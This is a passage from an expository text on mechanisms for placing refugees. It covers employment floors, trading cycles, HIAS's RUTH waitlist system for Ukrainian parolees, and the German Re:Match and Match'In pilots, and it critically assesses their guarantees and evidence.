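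For some families, however, no useful minimum would be possible. In the data that Olberg and Seuken simulated, 40 of the 100 families had at most a 10 per cent chance of work in any canton. The minimum could be a share of each family's own best chance, but if many families have their best chance in the same town, there may not be enough places to meet it. A personal minimum also rules out choices that an average floor can allow. A family that wanted to join a community like Lewiston's might have too low a chance of work there to meet its personal minimum, whereas under an average floor other families' better prospects could keep the average high enough.

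Under either kind of floor, a family can end up with a place it likes less than the one it has in the assignment with the highest predicted employment. In that assignment, Ada has Hill, her second choice. If Cleo draws the first turn and the floor is 40 per cent, Cleo takes Hill and Ada goes to Port, her last choice. Trading from an endowment would prevent this.

A government might want to offer this protection and still control the average. In *Efficient Market Design with Distributional Objectives*, Hafalir, Kojima and Yenmez (2022) studied a closely related problem, in which a mechanism starts from an existing assignment and must do at least as well on a policy goal, such as how different groups are spread across institutions. They found that in general no mechanism can do this and also be constrained-efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof. For goals with a property similar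 to concavity, they constructed a mechanism that does, based on trading cycles.

A floor on average employment usually doesn't fit such conditions. Suppose the floor leaves room to lose 30 percentage points in total. One family's move might use all 30, while two other families' moves might use 15 each. If the first family moves, neither of the others can. A couple creates the same obstacle in a town with two places. Because of this obstacle, Kawase's version of trading cycles can't handle an employment floor either.

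## Systems that asked refugees where they wanted to live

The tests in the previous two sections used preferences that researchers had made up or inferred from people's moves. A few recent programmes have asked refugees where they wanted to live. None of those described here used trading cycles to place anyone, although the American agency HIAS considered it.

HIAS had to find a new way to place people after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The US government set up Uniting for Ukraine, which offered Ukrainians humanitarian parole, a permission to stay in the country for up to two years. Each applicant first needed a private sponsor in the United States who promised housing and financial and social support. In *Optimizing Sponsored Humanitarian Parole*, Farajzadeh, Killea and colleagues (2023) describe RUTH (Refugees Uniting Through HIAS), the system they built with HIAS to match families with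 sponsors. They know of no earlier system that used refugees' own preferences to place them in practice.

### Families and sponsors who arrive at different times

Unlike a school district, which knows every pupil and seat before it runs its mechanism, HIAS did not know the families or sponsors in advance. Sponsors signed up one at a time, at rates that varied widely by city, while new families kept joining. Every match was final because the family and the sponsor then went through a long application together. A family offered a sponsor in Denver therefore had to weigh that place against the chance of one in New York next month.

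A ranking of cities isn't enough to make that choice, because it doesn't show how long the family would wait for a better one. Write v(ℓ) for the value a family puts on location ℓ, measured in days of waiting, and w(ℓ) for the wait it expects there. The family should accept a sponsor in location m today if

v(m) ≥ v(ℓ) − w(ℓ)

for every other location ℓ. This assumes that families care only about the average wait, and not about the risk of a much longer one.

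Neil Thakral had studied the same problem in public housing, where applicants wait for flats in particular buildings. RUTH uses his multiple-waitlist procedure from 2016 with small changes:

1. Every family joins a main queue in order of arrival. Each location also has a queue of its own, which is empty at the start.
2. When a sponsor signs up, HIAS looks first at the queue for the sponsor's location. The sponsor goes to the first family there that they can host.
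3. If that queue holds no suitable family, HIAS offers the sponsor to the first suitable family in the main queue.
4. The family can accept, which completes the match. Otherwise it joins the queue for one location of its choice, with the help of HIAS's estimates of the waits.
5. After a refusal, HIAS offers the sponsor to the next suitable family in the main queue. If nobody accepts, the sponsor waits.

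A family is suitable if the sponsor has enough room and can support its medical needs, if neither side has a religious objection, and if the family is willing to live in that location.

Suppose the Bondars are first in the main queue, the Melnyks are second, and a sponsor signs up in Denver. The Bondars are willing to wait up to 60 days longer for New York than for Denver, and up to 55 days longer for Los Angeles. HIAS expects to find them a sponsor in either city in about 40 days. Compared with going to Denver now, waiting for New York is worth 60 − 40 = 20 days to them, and waiting for Los Angeles is worth 15. They decline Denver and join the queue for New York. HIAS offers the Denver sponsor to the Melnyks, who accept, and the next suitable sponsor in New York goes to the Bondars.

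The Bondars get only one such choice. If they later turn down a sponsor in New York, they leave the automatic system, and HIAS staff try to match them by hand.

### What the procedure guarantees

A family's preferences don't affect when its first offer comes or how long the queues are at that point. The family can then choose the sponsor or any of the queues, so it does best by choosing the option it prefers. Farajzadeh and colleagues conclude that the procedure is strategy-proof. It is also efficient and free of justified envy, because families choose in order of arrival, much as they do in a serial dictatorship.

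The matching is efficient and free of envy only in terms of what families can expect when they choose. The day after the Melnyks accept Denver, a sponsor might sign up in a city they like better and be matched with a family that joined after them. If that family would have preferred Denver, both families would have wanted to swap. According to Farajzadeh and colleagues, no mechanism can be both efficient and free of justified envy when judged afterward, with full knowledge of who arrived when.

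The guarantee of honesty also doesn't cover lies about which locations a family would consider, because Farajzadeh and colleagues treat a location's suitability as a fixed fact. Families report these locations to HIAS, and the procedure skips a family when a sponsor appears anywhere else. Suppose the Bondars had falsely ruled out Denver. They would have kept their place at the front of the main queue and, with no one else waiting for New York or Los Angeles, would have had the next offer from either city. If sponsors sign up at random times, about every 40 days in each city, the first of the two would come after 20 days on average, halving the Bondars' expected wait for a city they like. Few families would think of this lie, especially as they would need to know that they were near the front of the queue.

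Overrides by HIAS staff also weakened the guarantees. Soon after the launch, staff asked to be able to override the algorithm, and the developers gave them a control panel for matching families by hand, moving them between queues, or suspending them. Staff needed this to deal with emergencies and constraints that the data didn't include. But when they give a New York sponsor to a family outside the New York queue, the families in that queue wait longer than HIAS told them to expect. A family may also gain by telling staff whatever is most likely to get it matched by hand. Farajzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that overrides compromise the algorithm's guarantees but call them a critical adaptation.

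HIAS also changed the order of the main queue. At first it rotated among four shorter queues, for families with medical needs, families with friends in the United States, families with children, and everyone else. It intended to be fair and give vulnerable families some priority, but the waits in these queues soon became very unequal. HIAS replaced them with a single queue ordered only by time already spent waiting.

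### Why HIAS didn't use trading cycles

The developers discussed top trading cycles (TTC) with HIAS early in the project. They also considered serial dictatorship, which can't account for sponsors who rank families differently, and deferred acceptance, which can be inefficient when a sponsor has room for several families. TTC can handle both situations, but RUTH did not yet include either, so HIAS had no immediate use for TTC's main advantages over the simpler procedures.

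The main drawback of TTC was delay, because it needs a pool of families and sponsors, which takes time to build up. About a fifth of the applicants were still in Ukraine, and sponsors who heard nothing for weeks might lose interest. HIAS wanted quick matches, respect for the order of the queue, some choice for families, and a process simple enough to explain to sponsors. The multiple-waitlist procedure offered all of these, though it gave families only a little choice.

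An agency could compromise by running TTC at regular intervals, each time with the new arrivals and everyone still waiting from earlier runs. Farajzadeh and colleagues simulated this with RUTH's data and had sponsors rank the suitable families by religion and then by size. They measured the average position of the assigned location on the family's list:

| Method | Average rank | Average wait of matched families |
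|---|---|---|
| TTC every 24 days | 3.20 | 47 days |
| TTC every 80 days | 2.44 | 83 days |
| RUTH | 4.07 | 20 days |

With longer intervals, families had more sponsors to choose from and got places higher on their lists, but they waited much longer. Even with a run every 24 days, the average wait was nearly two intervals, so many families must have gone through at least one run without a match.

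RUTH did worse on average rank than either version of TTC. Farajzadeh and colleagues prefer a measure that adjusts for the length of each family's list: the share of locations on the list that the family ranked above the one it got. A second choice out of five scores 0.2, and a fourth choice out of twenty scores 0.15. The longer interval improved TTC's average on this measure from 0.38 to 0.26. TTC needed waits four times as long as RUTH's to equal RUTH's score.

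The comparison rests on only 13 families in RUTH, the number with complete rankings after Farajzadeh and colleagues excluded manual matches. They had also concluded that families' choices below third place might be poorly informed, and an average rank of 4.07 depends heavily on those choices. It is credible that waiting longer gets families places they rank higher, since a larger pool gives them more options, but 13 families are too few to show how much higher.

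The simulation also does not show how much the families gained from trading. TTC differs from serial dictatorship here only because the simulated sponsors ranked families differently from one another. Much of the improvement at longer intervals probably came from having more sponsors in the pool, which would also improve matches under serial dictatorship.

Repeated runs would also make it harder to define an honest ranking. In a single run, no family can gain by misreporting its ranking. But a family that would rather wait for New York than go to Denver has to leave Denver off its list. Whether that is wise depends on who signs up before the next run. RUTH gives families an estimate of the wait when they make this decision.

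### What the Ukrainian families wanted

By mid-April 2023, RUTH had helped 40 families, with 136 members, move to the United States. This total includes families whom HIAS staff matched by hand. Matched families had waited 16 days on average, but the average for all families, including those still waiting, was 73 days. These waiting times are partly estimates, because the first version of RUTH didn't record when families joined and the developers had to fill in the missing dates.

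Only four families turned down a sponsor to join the queue for a particular location. They chose San Francisco or New York, and two of them got a sponsor there, one after 41 days and the other after 50. All the other families took the first sponsor they were offered. This may mean that the first offer was usually good enough, or that people fleeing a war didn't feel able to wait.

HIAS originally asked families to rank every location they would accept. Many left the form incomplete, so HIAS switched to asking which locations they would consider and which three they liked best. Acharya and colleagues had expected the same difficulty, so they let families leave most towns unranked.

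More than 85 families gave preferences. Los Angeles, New York and South Florida appeared most often among their top three choices, with San Francisco close behind. Sacramento was much less popular, although it has a well-known Ukrainian community. An agency that guessed the families' preferences from where other Ukrainians live would have overestimated Sacramento's appeal.

Farajzadeh and colleagues then tested whether a family's recorded characteristics could predict its top three locations. For each location, their model did no better than a guess that ignored the characteristics. They take this as a sign that preferences depend on things only the family knows. But the test is weak. If one family in ten puts a city in its top three, a model that always predicts "no" is right 90 per cent of the time, and a model that detects real differences between families may hardly do better. The sample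 was also small, so a larger study might still find patterns, but until then it is safer to ask families for their preferences than to predict them.

An agency can also use families' stated preferences to decide where to look for sponsors. Farajzadeh and colleagues simulated several years of arrivals, with as many sponsors as families. They compared a version in which every location attracted sponsors at the same rate with one in which more sponsors came from the locations that families wanted. The second version had shorter queues within a few months and matched far more families in the long run. The model of families' choices was based on just 36 acceptances and four refusals, but the general point doesn't depend on precise figures, because no matching rule can send many families to Los Angeles if hardly anyone there offers to host them.

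RUTH depended on a continuing supply of sponsors. In January 2025, the US government stopped accepting new sponsors' applications under Uniting for Ukraine.

### Re:Match: from Poland to German cities

Families in RUTH named the places they liked. Two pilot projects in Germany instead asked people what they needed from a place and used a computer to find the town that fitted best, as Jones and Teytelboym had suggested for Britain.

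The Berlin Governance Platform, a think tank, ran Re:Match with Pairity, a Canadian organisation that supplied the algorithm. The project moved Ukrainian refugees from Poland to German cities that volunteered to take them. It could do this without involving national authorities because EU rules on temporary protection, unlike those for other asylum seekers, didn't tie Ukrainians to the first country they reached. *Re:Match* (Smith, Celeste and colleagues, 2024) reports that 78 people in 34 households moved to six municipalities between April and September 2023. *From Arrival to Belonging* (Celeste, Ertl and colleagues, 2024) reports that a second phase in 2024 involved 59 people and seven municipalities. *Datengestütztes Matching von Schutzsuchenden und Städten* (Ertl, Celeste and colleagues, 2025) gives the total as 137 people in 52 households and eight cities.

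Interviewers asked participants about their education, work, family and health, and asked how much they cared about 16 features of a city, such as its size, childcare, job training and Ukrainian community. The municipalities reported their available housing, job markets, schools, cultural groups and medical services, and updated these details for each group of arrivals.

The algorithm first rules out cities that can't house a family or meet its medical needs. It then scores each remaining city for each family by the features that family cares about, and searches for the assignment with the highest total score. For ten households, this meant comparing about seven million possibilities.

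As in outcome-based placement, a family may get a poor match if that helps the others enough. Such a rule also isn't generally strategy-proof, since Cleo gained from a false ranking under a similar rule earlier. One Ukrainian in a focus group advised others to describe their needs honestly to get the most suitable match. That is probably sensible advice, since nobody knew what the other participants wanted, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee that honesty leads to the best match.

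Participants were better protected because they had up to a week to accept or refuse the match and could stay in Poland if they refused. In that sense, Re:Match was individually rational. Of those who received an offer, 42 per cent withdrew, and the rate was 60 per cent among households of four or more. Most households that withdrew cited an unrelated medical or personal emergency, and Smith and colleagues found no link between withdrawal and the quality of the match or the size of the city. The project later divided its third group into two rounds so that people on a waiting list could take the places of those who withdrew.

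Smith and colleagues count a feature as a top preference if it received one of a participant's three highest scores. These are some of the results for the first phase:

| Feature | Participants with this top preference | Share of them whose city met it |
|---|---|---|
| German courses | 100% | 100% |
| Quick access to private housing | 98% | 50% |
| Preferred city size | 89% | 65% |
| Job training | 89% | 78% |
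| Work in their own field | 85% | 91% |
| Ukrainian community | 67% | 65% |
| Nearness to friends or family | 29% | 25% |

High percentages don't necessarily mean that the algorithm did well. If every city offers German courses, even a random assignment scores 100 per cent on that feature. Smith and colleagues also note that the courses counted may not have had free places. Without a comparison with Germany's usual method of distribution, it's unclear how much the algorithm improved the matching.

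The interviews showed that stated preferences can be unreliable. Nearly half the participants put a large city first, often because they assumed that small German towns lacked services and good trains. Staff began to explain that finding a flat quickly might be harder in a large city. About a month after the move, 65 per cent of the 43 adults surveyed said they wouldn't have preferred another city, while 21 per cent would rather have gone to Düsseldorf. Advice from staff can help families make better choices, but interviewers with places to fill in small towns also have a reason to talk people out of wanting a large city.

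Berlin Governance Platform's *Transition to Stability* (2025) covers the first phase after a year. Of the 32 adults who answered, 91 per cent still lived in their matched city and the others had moved no more than 80 kilometres away. Almost nine in ten said taking part had been a good decision, and 63 per cent said the city was still a good match. Just over half were in full-time German classes. Only 12 per cent had a job, including those who combined work with education, compared with 18 per cent in a national survey of Ukrainian refugees.

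These findings do not establish what the matching achieved. Twelve per cent of 32 people is about four, so the gap in employment means little, and many participants were mothers with children, a group in which few had jobs in the national survey either. People who had left their city may have been less likely to reply. Ukrainians on benefits could also face limits on moving, so staying is a poor measure of contentment. The project's own partners carried out the evaluations without a control group. The Migration Policy Institute's *Why Matching Matters* describes tools like Re:Match as promising but lacking rigorous evaluation data.

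The Berlin Governance Platform has since started a successor project. *Re:MatchJob* describes new workshops with employment experts, municipalities and refugees to add criteria that help people find work.

### Match'In: advice for German officials

Match'In is for asylum seekers already in Germany. The federal system distributes them among the states by a quota based on tax revenue and population, and the states usually assign them to municipalities by quota too. The universities of Hildesheim and Erlangen-Nuremberg worked with four states to take people's needs into account when assigning them to municipalities. They tested the method between 2021 and 2025 in over 20 municipalities, with adults who had come alone.

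The questionnaires covered about 60 criteria, including health, qualifications, languages, family ties and hobbies. Asylum seekers could also say whether they wanted to live close to nature or near people who shared their language or religion. According to Bendel and Müller's *Match'In* (2024), the software uses case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by comparing it with stored examples. It constructs a profile of an ideal municipality for each person and ranks the real municipalities by how closely their profiles match it.

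Officials then decide where the person goes, so Match'In isn't a complete mechanism in the sense used so far. Its ranking doesn't determine who should get the last place in a town that suits two people equally well, and there is no guarantee that an asylum seeker can't gain by giving false answers.

By 10 September 2024, officials had made 40 final placements in Hesse and 38 in Rhineland-Palatinate. Scores for municipalities in Rhineland-Palatinate ranged from 27 to 67 per cent. FAU Erlangen-Nuremberg's *“Match’In” Pilot Project* (2025), a summary of the final results, concludes that different municipalities suit different people, so Match'In matches people to places better than a largely random distribution does.

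The range of scores alone can't support this conclusion. In Rhineland-Palatinate, rural districts scored at most 39 per cent while cities scored up to 67, perhaps because cities offer more services to everyone. If the same towns scored highest for everybody, moving people between them would help some only by making others worse off, as in the simple formula for employment. To show a gain, the researchers would need to compare the average score of the actual placements with the average under the usual quotas. That comparison would still measure fit only by the software's own criteria.

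The evidence is better on whether offices can use the method. Officials in the participating states applied it in their normal work, and FAU Erlangen-Nuremberg reports broad acceptance, including among people who were sceptical at first. Municipalities welcomed having a say. But collecting the data took a lot of time, and Bendel and Müller don't claim that the participants or municipalities were representative. The main conclusions published in 2025 don't include any effect on employment or on how long people stayed.

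A second phase runs from 2025 to 2027. Hesse is paying for an app that lets asylum seekers enter their own details instead of going through a social worker. In Rhineland-Palatinate, the researchers are extending the method to families. Match'In (2026) says this requires a procedure that considers every member's needs without disadvantaging anyone because of age, gender or special needs. A town with the right job for a parent may not have the right clinic for a child, so the software will need a way to weigh one against the other.
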